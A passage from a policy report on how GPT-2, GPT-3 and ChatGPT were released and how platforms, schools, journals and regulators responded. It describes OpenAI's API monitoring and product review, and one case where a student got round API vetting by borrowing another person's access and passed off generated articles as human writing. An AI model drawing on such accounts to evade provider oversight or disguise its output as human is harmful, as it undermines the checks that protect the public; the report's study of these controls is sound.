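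Commercial incentives also helped others train large models. Google's cloud computing team gave free computing to Leahy and the Brown students, and helped the Grover and Salesforce teams, probably in part to show that its chips were good for this work. One of the Brown students said that Google's team asked them to release their model quietly.

OpenAI's restrictions on researchers also encouraged replication. Zellers's colleagues had applied for access to GPT-2, and OpenAI offered them a demo of one of the smaller versions, without the weights or any control over sampling. They built Grover instead. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 at first. More generous access for researchers might have given institutions more time to respond, although each extra copy of the weights could have leaked. With GPT-3, OpenAI largely avoided this problem by keeping the model on its own servers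 and letting researchers query it there.

### Hype or precedent

Many language researchers disliked the February announcement. Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai, writing the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), described a largely negative reaction and the accusation that OpenAI was courting the media. He did not claim to know whether the company should have released the model. The digital rights group EFF also left that question open, but it thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

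The charge of hype had some basis. OpenAI let journalists try GPT-2 before other researchers could, while it was raising money and moving away from being a non-profit. On some standard tests, the model improved only slightly on earlier ones. But Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn about a new capability without seeming to claim credit for it. Researchers who compete for credit will tend to hear the warning as a boast, whether or not it is sincere.

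In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that withholding GPT-2 was the wrong way to protect the public. He reasoned that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know what they can do, whereas physically destructive ones such as nuclear weapons have to be restricted because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Photoshop did little damage, in his view, because everyone had heard of it, and an openly available GPT-2 would likewise teach the public to distrust text.

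This argument is more convincing for a single forged story than for a flood of spam or fake reviews, which can do harm by volume even if readers are suspicious. Zhang also accepted that a short delay might be sensible for an especially dangerous model, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date in the near future. In practice, then, he objected mostly to the length of staged release and its lack of a fixed end.

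The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued the opposite, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It also argued that considering misuse before release was the only sustainable way for AI research to progress. On this view, withholding the full model could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless, because it gave laboratories a precedent for later models.

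There is some evidence that it did. OpenAI completed its schedule in November even though larger models were already available, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case. In early 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft did not share the weights of a 17-billion-parameter language model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that concern about text generation explained Microsoft's decision, though companies also have commercial reasons not to share models.

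OpenAI also released its 2021 image model CLIP in stages, and doing so taught it about how people would use the model. It had expected people to classify pictures with CLIP and had worried about surveillance, but users soon found that they could use it to steer programs that generate images.

If a warning comes too early, people may take the next one less seriously. Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024 and drew a comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 by then.

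### Institutions outside research

Few institutions outside AI research seem to have used the nine months. The organisations in OpenAI's timeline of the first six months are almost all laboratories, start-ups and universities. One exception is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. It held a dinner with OpenAI about publication norms and later drew up questions for researchers to consider before releasing a model. Salesforce worked through these questions before it published CTRL but kept its answers confidential.

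The other exception is the US Congress, where OpenAI testified in June about synthetic media, including text. A hearing is part of the assessment stage of a response, well short of a working measure. Neither OpenAI's timeline nor Shevlane's history mentions a regulator, election authority, school system or social media platform that put a safeguard in place because of GPT-2.

Part of the reason may be that all four partners were universities. OpenAI invited organisations that the technology might affect to get in touch, but it is not clear that any received the larger models. Detection was the most obvious thing for a platform to work on, but OpenAI's results suggested that no available detector was good enough to use alone.

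But institutions also had little to respond to. OpenAI warned of a possible harm, found hardly any sign of it, and then released the model. An election office that did nothing in 2019 suffered no documented harm, so its inaction is poor evidence of how it would respond to a warning about a more dangerous capability.

OpenAI had hoped the public would become more sceptical, but most people could not do much with a file of weights. In May 2019, a developer named Adam King put the newly released version on a website called TalkToTransformer, where anyone could type a sentence and see how GPT-2 continued it.

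## Restricted developer access compared with an open chat interface

Adam King could build TalkToTransformer because OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights. OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From June 2020 it offered access through an API, and it decided which programmers could use the model and what they could build with it. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a free chat interface to a successor model that anyone could use without approval. Closely related models were already available through the API, so the two releases give some idea of how much the form of access matters on its own.

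### How programmers used GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. A user could describe a task, add an example or two, such as an English word with its French translation, and have the model continue the pattern. The researchers who built it did not want to draw attention to the model's capabilities. According to Shevlane, they delayed their paper, deliberately made it dull, and published it in May 2020 without a blog post.

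Meanwhile, other staff were turning an internal tool for trying out the model into OpenAI's first commercial product. The API opened on 11 June as a private beta, a trial for selected customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the API would be free for two months. Programmers had to apply and wait, and OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September (OpenAI, 2020).

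Approved users could reach GPT-3 through the Playground, a web page where they typed some text and read the model's continuation, or through the API, which let them build the model into a product. OpenAI set a quota for each account and by default showed only the model's five most likely candidates for each next word. Both limits made it harder to misuse the model at scale or to train a copy of it on its output.

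OpenAI's staff reviewed each product before a developer with an account could launch it. They asked who would use it, how risky and open-ended it was, and how the developer would handle misuse. They could then request changes, such as requiring users to log in. OpenAI allowed some uses outright, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

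OpenAI was especially wary of products that let people generate any text they liked, including general chatbots. A developer could narrow a product through the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a chatbot meant to answer only questions about mathematics. The software adds each user's question to a short scripted dialogue in which the chatbot answers two mathematical questions and declines one about a presidential election. The developer hopes GPT-3 will follow the pattern and decline other questions outside mathematics. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether the product was still sending the scripted dialogue.

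By March 2021, GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read. OpenAI therefore built classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, including one that looked for political content. It also gave developers a tool for spotting toxic output, and its staff sometimes tried out finished products. OpenAI could cut off any customer who broke the rules.

In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring picked up sexual stories about children in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3 to continue the player's story. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter, and they did. Some players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

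OpenAI missed a different kind of misuse in the summer of 2020. Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3, but he found a doctoral student who would run his prompts through the API. For two weeks he posted about one machine-written self-help article a day, and one of them reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and he stopped when he chose to. The articles looked harmless, but Porr passed them off as human writing, which OpenAI could not have seen from the text alone. His case also shows that approving users works only if they do not share their access.

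### Selling access instead of publishing weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API rather than publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations except large companies could have afforded to run the largest models themselves, but smaller ones could use the API. And if an application turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could still restrict access.

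An employee also told Shevlane that a product would help OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, by showing that OpenAI could make money. Commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, so it is hard to tell from the decision which OpenAI would have put first if they had conflicted. Shevlane suspects that the company would have withheld the weights for a long time even without a product to sell.

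Shevlane calls this kind of arrangement structured access. The developer lets people use a model while controlling what they do with it and preventing them from copying or altering it. This is possible because a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy and pass on, and a tool when it runs on a computer. A developer can keep the file and lend out the tool, limiting what people can use it for and withdrawing access when it chooses.

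Shevlane thinks withholding part of the information works badly because no part of the model file enables only harmful uses. Microsoft published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its replies, because the replies were often offensive. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. GPT-2's staged release had a similar weakness, since the smaller versions were worse at useful tasks as well as harmful ones.

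With an API, OpenAI could allow one use of GPT-3 and forbid another. Its rules soon covered uses whose risks had hardly been discussed for GPT-2, such as medical diagnosis, sorting tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal information from data. Shevlane suggests that developers focus more on a risk once they have some way to control it.

The API also made mistakes easier to correct. Each GPT-2 release was permanent, so OpenAI had to guess from the smaller versions how people might misuse the larger ones. With GPT-3, it could offer the largest model from the start, watch what customers did and tighten the rules later. This partly solves Collingridge's dilemma. But banning a use it has already permitted disrupts paying customers, so the company has a reason not to. Effects that build up slowly, such as changes in employment, may also not be apparent from the logs.

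OpenAI could not control how others used the ideas in its papers, which showed that making models much larger made them much more capable. Several Chinese groups went on to build similar models. Connor Leahy, the student who had kept his GPT-2 replica private, told Shevlane that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out.

Critics objected that the API concentrated power in one company. Shevlane largely accepts this but thinks the arrangement makes AI easier for governments to regulate. A regulator can order one provider to block a use, whereas with open weights it would have to search the whole market for offenders. Shevlane also disputes the common claim that publishing a model democratises it, because people who download a model can use it but gain no say over how others use it. Some tools also mostly strengthen those who already have power. The police would still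 make the arrests, for example, even if handcuffs were widely available.

This is a good argument for regulated APIs but a weaker one for OpenAI's API in 2020, when no law specified which uses the company should permit. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that small companies should not make such decisions, but that OpenAI had to because there were no decent rules.

### The end of the waiting list

OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, after 17 months, so programmers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) said progress with its safeguards had made this possible. It had introduced models that followed instructions better and a free filter for unwanted content, and it could now monitor for misuse and review products before launch.

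Developers still needed approval to launch a product, but not to experiment or do research. OpenAI banned nine categories of content, including malware, spam and political campaigning. It banned all adult content because its systems could not reliably distinguish acceptable from harmful material, and said it intended to allow more as its filters improved.

In this report's terms, GPT-3 changed from restricted to open API access on 18 November 2021. The response window for GPT-3's abilities closed no later than that date, about 18 months after the paper announced them. Unvetted people could now use the model, though they could not yet sell a product based on it.

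### ChatGPT and its growth

ChatGPT opened a year later, on 30 November 2022, and was free during what OpenAI (2022) called a research preview. Users needed an account but no approval or programming skill. They typed a message and could ask follow-up questions. A filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, and users could report bad answers from the same page. OpenAI said it wanted this feedback to find problems it did not know about, and it ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

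The model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early in 2022. To adapt it for conversation, OpenAI's trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model on them. The trainers then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score replies, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

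OpenAI's launch post compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, using a trick question about Columbus arriving in America in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could still give plausible but wrong answers, and that rewording a question might change the reply.

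OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that the company had shelved the chatbot earlier that autumn in favour of more specialised products. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

The most famous estimate of ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, is probably the least reliable. Hu (2023) reported it in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The estimate came from the bank UBS, which relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic from outside. People who knew the actual figures told the New York Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about five million visits a day. Willison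 thought these figures were much more trustworthy. Even 30 million is at least 300 times the "tens of thousands of developers" that OpenAI said were using its platform in November 2021, though that number excludes people who used the developers' products.

### What was already on the API

OpenAI's staff said the technology behind ChatGPT was not especially new. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making models do what users want, told MIT Technology Review that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year (*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, 2023). Popular Science counted more than 300 other tools built on GPT-3, most of them for businesses. Davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT's model, came out at about the same time as ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

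Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was puzzled by how surprised people were. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said that the model had been on the API for about ten months and that he had expected somebody to build a chatbot with it. He said OpenAI kept encouraging developers to do so, then gave up and built one itself.

This leaves out OpenAI's own rules. According to a note published with the transcript, the company for a long time disallowed most of the interesting uses of chatbots, and Shevlane describes its guidelines similarly. The review process may therefore have delayed the product that showed the public what these models could do. That is a drawback of restricting access, though the rules would also have delayed any harm the product might have caused.

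A commenter on the transcript attributed the excitement about ChatGPT to OpenAI's decision to release it free to the public. The commenter said that Anthropic had trained an extremely similar conversational model much earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity. If so, similar technology drew wide attention only when a company released it in a public chat window.

Besides being more visible, ChatGPT was trained for conversation, which made it easier to use and sometimes more sensible, as the Columbus example shows. Price mattered too, since API customers paid for what they used. But in mid-2022 an official or head teacher could already have used the API to find out whether a computer could write a passable essay. Most had no reason to look until ChatGPT was in the news. The next section covers how they responded.

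### The two channels compared

| | GPT-3 with restricted API access | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Approved programmers and researchers, and the users of their products | Anyone who opens an account |
| How fast use can grow | As fast as OpenAI approves people and products | As fast as people sign up and the servers can cope |
| What the provider sees | Requests, outputs and plans for products, but little about the people using them | Whole conversations and the accounts behind them |
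| What outsiders see | Finished products, research papers and examples that users post | The model's answers to their own questions |
| Who answers for harm in practice | The product's maker, under rules that OpenAI enforces | OpenAI |
| How access ends | OpenAI cuts off a customer, whose product then stops working | OpenAI closes an account or shuts down the service |

Although access to GPT-3 was restricted, early users posted striking examples online, and worldwide searches for the model peaked in late July 2020, almost two months after the paper came out. But most people saw only results that others chose to show them. A journalist without access could report that GPT-3 had written a good essay but could not find out how many bad ones it had written first. With ChatGPT, a teacher could type in next week's homework and judge the answer.

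Neither channel lets outsiders see how everyone else uses the model. OpenAI knew what each approved GPT-3 product was for but published only selected examples. Shevlane thought it should have released statistics, such as the share of use that went to customer service or to lawyers searching documents. Without them, social scientists mostly studied harms they could imagine from a machine that writes text, such as propaganda, and could easily have missed others. The statistics would also have helped regulators decide where to look first.

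OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a 2025 study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations, using methods designed to protect users' privacy. By then ChatGPT was almost three years old and had 700 million weekly users. A public interface gives institutions immediate access to the model, but they may still wait years for good evidence about how people use it.

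Responsibility is easier to trace with ChatGPT, because OpenAI runs both the model and the product. With AI Dungeon, it was split between the game's makers, who dealt with the players and added the filter, and OpenAI, which had detected the problem and could have ended the game's access to GPT-3. A regulator investigating a product like AI Dungeon would need information from both companies.

OpenAI can withdraw access through either channel. In its comment to a US government agency on open models, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The hackers could have continued if they had been running the models on their own machines. Closing one person's account is simple, but cutting off an API customer also affects everyone who relies on that customer's product.

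The channels also differ in how often the model changes. In June 2023, OpenAI employee Logan Kilpatrick said that API models did not change without notice. Willison (2023) noted that this promise did not mention ChatGPT, and suspected that ChatGPT was updated more often. A school's test results for the chat version may therefore be out of date by the next term, whereas a software company on the API can keep using the version it tested.

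### Public chatbots on the API, and an API open to everyone

Suppose OpenAI approves a travel company as an API customer, and the company puts a chatbot on its website for visitors whom nobody has vetted. Whether access is still restricted depends on what the chatbot will do. If it only answers questions about train times, the public has gained very little of the model's ability. If it passes any request to the model, the company has in effect opened a public interface on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI's reviewers worried about this because an app that merely wrapped the model would have bypassed their other controls.

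Products in between are harder to classify. AI Dungeon was a fantasy game, but players could steer its stories almost anywhere. Shevlane mentions a programmer who used it to test GPT-3 by asking a character named John whether a set of brackets matched. So by April 2021 at the latest, people without OpenAI's approval could explore GPT-3's general abilities through a game. The response window for some of those abilities had closed at least seven months before the waiting list ended.

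A restriction on developer access should be judged by what the least restricted user can do with the model. A narrow chatbot leaves most of the restriction in place, while an open-ended one removes it, regardless of the contract between the provider and the developer. The provider can judge this only if it knows what its customers are building, which is a good reason to review products before launch.

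An API that anyone can join with a credit card makes a model generally available, although the word "API" suggests that only programmers can use it. After November 2021, anyone in a supported country could sign up, type into a text box in the Playground and read GPT-3's answer without writing any code. ChatGPT later added free use, training for conversation and a design meant for ordinary people.

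An open API therefore closes the response window just as a public interface does, since a spammer or fraudster can sign up for either. Institutions are likely to notice an open API later than a public interface, though, so in that respect it is closer to restricted access. GPT-3 was in this position for a year, during which the people most likely to misuse it could get access and most of the institutions that might have responded did not know it existed.

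### Independent research through an API

Academic critics complained that an API gave them too little to study. BigScience, the group that later built BLOOM, objected that many academic organisations could not get access to models such as GPT-3. Those with access still lacked the training data and the intermediate versions saved during training, so they could not answer many questions about the models' abilities and biases.

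Shevlane's interviews support much of this. Researchers could not see GPT-3's weights or its activations, the internal signals the model produces as it processes text. Leahy told Shevlane that almost everything interesting about GPT-3 happened at this hidden stage. Another researcher pointed out that, without the training data, nobody could be sure whether an impressive answer was new or copied from the internet. Quotas were a more ordinary problem, and one academic described a student who planned experiments around what was left of the month's quota.

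OpenAI's main response was a programme that gave academics free access. Within months it included more than 15 universities, many more than OpenAI had worked with on GPT-2. One research group used GPT-3 so heavily that it was briefly the equivalent of OpenAI's third-biggest customer, and the company had to discuss the cost with the group.

Academics learned a good deal through restricted access. They tested GPT-3's mathematics and truthfulness, and Abid and colleagues found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims. Other users got much better code from it than OpenAI's own staff had. An OpenAI employee argued that people studying models' internal workings did not need the largest models, because they still understood so little about small ones.

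This answers the complaint only in part. Findings about a small model may not hold for a large one, which may have important abilities the small one lacks. OpenAI also chose which academics to admit. In September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and was giving priority to research on fairness and representation. Even with good intentions, a company that selects its own examiners can leave out questions others would have asked. Dropping the waiting list helped because researchers no longer needed approval, but they still saw only what the API exposed.

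Shevlane proposes ways to give researchers more access without releasing the weights. A researcher could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. The developer could let academics search the training data without downloading it, or offer versions from different stages of training through the API. A shared organisation could host models from many laboratories and decide who gets which kind of access, so that developers would not make those decisions alone.

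### Both channels in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now each offer both a chat app, with free and paid versions, and an API that is generally open to any programmer. The chat apps have grown very large. In July 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed a billion users. In December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 1.2 billion, of whom more than 100 million paid.

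Many organisations now use the chat app itself. OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users. A bank can therefore use the same model through the chat app, in software it buys and through an API its programmers call, with different people responsible for each.

In 2020, OpenAI vetted everyone who wanted to use GPT-3. By 2026, AI companies mostly reserved vetting for their newest and most capable models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

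## How institutions responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without advance notice, so institutions had no time to prepare a response before the release. This table shows the number of days from that date to each institution's first measure and to the main changes that followed.

| Institution | First measure | Days after release | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Temporary ban on generated answers | 5 | Yes, it became standing policy |
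| ICML, a machine-learning conference | Ban on generated text in papers | 33–36 | In part; the organisers narrowed it within days |
| New York City public schools | Block on school networks and devices | 32–62 (January 2023) | No; the district lifted it on day 169 |
| Springer Nature journals | No AI authors; authors must document use | 32–62 (January 2023) | *Science* later moved to a similar rule |
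| *Science* journals | No AI authors; no generated text or images | 57 | In part; the journals relaxed the text ban later in 2023 |
| Italian data protection authority | Order to stop processing data of people in Italy | 120 | No; ChatGPT returned on day 149 after OpenAI made changes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Draft rules on public generative AI services | 132 | In part; softer final rules took effect on day 258 |
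| European Parliament | Committee vote for duties on general-purpose models | 162 | In part; a negotiated version applied from day 976 |

Anyone could try ChatGPT on the first day, so differences in access explain almost none of the variation in response times, which ranged from five days to 976. An organisation that controls a website, a school network or a submission form can change its rules at a meeting. A regulator has to show that someone has probably broken an existing law, and a parliament has to agree on a new one. These institutions all became known for reacting, so a typical school or journal may well have taken longer.

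### Bans in the first two months

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, responded first, by temporarily banning ChatGPT. Spiria's *ChatGPT temporarily banned on Stack Overflow* (2022) reports that users had posted thousands of generated answers by 5 December, and that checking one often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes the moderators' complaint that the answers were often wrong but looked good and were very easy to produce. The moderators could act without a briefing about the model because the harm was already on their site and they had the power to stop it.

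They called the ban temporary while they consulted users, but it stayed in place. In January 2024, Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, made its banner about the policy permanent. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that the ban was still in place when the company began testing AI-written answers on sister sites. Those answers stay hidden until community members have checked and edited them.

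*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit, before and after Stack Overflow banned generated text. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex than those on Reddit, and readers voted for them more often. A wider cause, such as the arrival of ChatGPT itself, would probably have changed both sites in the same way. In an experiment with 440 participants, contributors also worked harder to show their knowledge when the rules restricted generated text.

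These results support the moderators' position on quality. But people also posted fewer questions and answers after the ban, and fewer newcomers contributed. These declines are harder to attribute to the ban, because programmers who could ask ChatGPT had less need to ask other people.

New York City's public schools, the largest system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT in January 2023. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023) gives safety and accuracy as the reasons, and Education Week (2023) also reports worries about cheating. The district added ChatGPT to a list of restricted sites that included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube. Los Angeles and other large districts blocked it too. Schools can block a site on their networks quickly, but this does little to prevent cheating because students could still use ChatGPT at home or on their phones.

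The schools chancellor reversed the policy on 18 May. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, Banks (2023) wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. Klein (2023) reported in *180 Degree Turn* that the district announced an AI Policy Lab in October, on day 308, to guide its approach. The lab was a place to work on policy rather than a finished policy. The earlier block is better treated as part of the district's assessment, so its response time was more than 308 days.

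Conferences and journals had to decide whether authors could use generated text. ICML put a ban into its call for papers in the first week of January, according to Slashdot's *Top AI Conference Bans Use of ChatGPT and AI Language Tools*. Researchers objected, including one quoted in VentureBeat's *That's so meta* who used such tools as a non-native English speaker and compared them to Photoshop. The organisers quickly issued *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM*, which explains that the ban was meant to cover only text produced entirely by a model and that authors could still use one to polish their own writing.

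Later that month, two leading publishers chose different rules. Springer Nature barred listing language models as authors and required authors to document any use of them (NISO, *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023). Nature's editorial announcing the policy, *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science*, justified the rules by the need for openness about methods and accepted that the tools had legitimate uses.

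*Science* was stricter. Its rule of 26 January, which the Webster University Library reproduces, also banned generated text, figures and images, and treated violations as scientific misconduct on a par with plagiarism. Later that year, it relaxed the ban on text and let authors use the tools if they disclosed it, but editors still decided case by case on exceptions for images and other media. In Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, the journal's editors acknowledge that they "initially took a very restrictive stance" while they watched how scientists responded.

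*Science* thus ended up with a policy close to Springer Nature's original one. Honest authors can easily follow a disclosure rule, while a ban on generated text depends much more on detection, and the detectors of early 2023 were poor.

### Conference rules by 2026

Three years after ChatGPT's release, the leading machine-learning conferences were writing rules on which uses of language models to allow at each stage of research. ICLR's organisers based their 2026 policies on the premise that researchers increasingly used the models, for tasks from finding ideas to writing code for experiments. They also warned that the models' output still included made-up facts, and that the models might be unsuitable for some parts of research and reviewing.

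ICML's *LLM Policy* sets out two policies on the use of language models in peer review, which the organisers adopted after surveying the research community twice in November 2025. Policy A forbids reviewers to use language models at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B permits some uses, such as help with understanding a paper. The organisers wanted to accommodate both reviewers who already relied on AI and authors who did not want their papers fed to a model.

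In January 2023, ICML had a one-sentence rule that it needed to explain within days. By 2026, it could draw on survey results and several years' experience. But the people who run these conferences are AI researchers, so their progress is a poor guide to how far schools or local governments have got.

### Italy's order and the annulled fine

On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days after the breach and 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. This made the service unavailable there. Liguori and Foco (2023) write that the authority's urgent investigation followed both the breach and months of "vast media coverage".

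The Garante did not need a new law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, already required companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people how they use it. In Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), dated 12 April, the authority listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month:

- publish a clear privacy notice and show it to users in Italy before they signed up
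- ask those users to declare that they were adults
- let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction was impossible
- let people object to the use of their data for training
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data

OpenAI had until 30 September to introduce a full age-verification system. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, when OpenAI said it had "met or clarified" the authority's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). DW found the new privacy options in Germany as well, so the order had some effect beyond Italy.

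The investigation took much longer. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided on a €15 million fine that November. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* covered the announcement in December. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had told people too little about it. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

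A court in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026, 1,204 days after ChatGPT's release (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. On 15 February 2024, the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment in the EU. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court disagreed because the proceedings were still open at the time, and held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland, as other national regulators had done.

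PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) summarises an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. They argue that perhaps no regulator can now judge what OpenAI did before February 2024, since the court did not say that Ireland could. They also think other foreign companies could repeat the sequence by launching without an EU office, complying with any emergency orders, and then opening an office in a country of their choice before any regulator reaches a final decision. The ruling came from a single judge at first instance, and a higher court could disagree.

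OpenAI's court case concerned only the 2024 decision, so the annulment did not affect the emergency order. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits that order with concrete changes to the product within weeks. Several other European authorities had opened investigations in 2023, but none had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The emergency order probably worked better because OpenAI could not serve Italian users until it complied, whereas it could contest a fine for years.

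Some regulators have since intervened earlier. In June 2024, the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed nearly a year later, after adding safeguards. The Garante has also banned DeepSeek's service in Italy. These cases fit the argument that experience with one public model prepares an institution for the next, though they involve the same few regulators using powers they already had in 2022.

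### New rules in China and the European Union

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

Library of Congress' *China* (2023) describes what changed in those three months. The draft made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data sources, required them to collect users' real identities, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The final rules dropped all three provisions. They require only "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data. The draft also required a security assessment before any public launch, while the final rules require one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

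The rules apply to services offered to the public, including through an API, but not to development and use that never reach the public. The regulator could move fairly fast because it already had rules for recommendation algorithms and extended their filing procedure to generative AI. It published the strict version as a draft and revised it before anyone had to comply, so it didn't have to withdraw a measure it had already imposed, as New York did.

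When ChatGPT was released, the EU was already considering the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. On 11 May 2023, two parliamentary committees voted 84 to 7 to add duties for foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers of models such as GPT would also have to disclose that output was machine-made and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes these duties as perhaps the most significant change from earlier drafts. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

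Parliament's vote was not binding, because Parliament still had to negotiate with national governments. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects in those talks. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the countries that challenged Parliament's approach. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.

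### Responses to GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022

The EU began to deal with general-purpose models before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was available only through an API. Much of this work took place in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and the country that holds it drafts compromise texts for the others to discuss.

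Slovenia's text of 29 November 2021 left general-purpose AI outside the EU's AI Act unless someone used it in a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). OpenAI had dropped GPT-3's waiting list 11 days earlier. A progress report by the Council of the EU (2022) shows that governments discussed the text in January 2022 and that France then took over the drafting.

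Critics objected that Slovenia's approach put all the responsibility on small companies that built products with someone else's model and probably couldn't inspect or repair it. New Statesman reported that the backlash led to a "major U-turn". On 13 May 2022, France proposed covering general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes (Open Future, *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope*, 2022). The proposal (Council of the EU, 2022) defined these systems regardless of how a provider brought them to market, so changing the release mode would not have taken a model outside the definition.

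The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, used GPT-3 as evidence for stricter rules. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites the model's anti-Muslim bias, its unexpected ability to write simple programs, and a chatbot built on it that had recommended suicide. The institute wanted providers to assess foreseeable misuse and pass an outside check before putting a system on the market. It argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default because they could spread into new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts".

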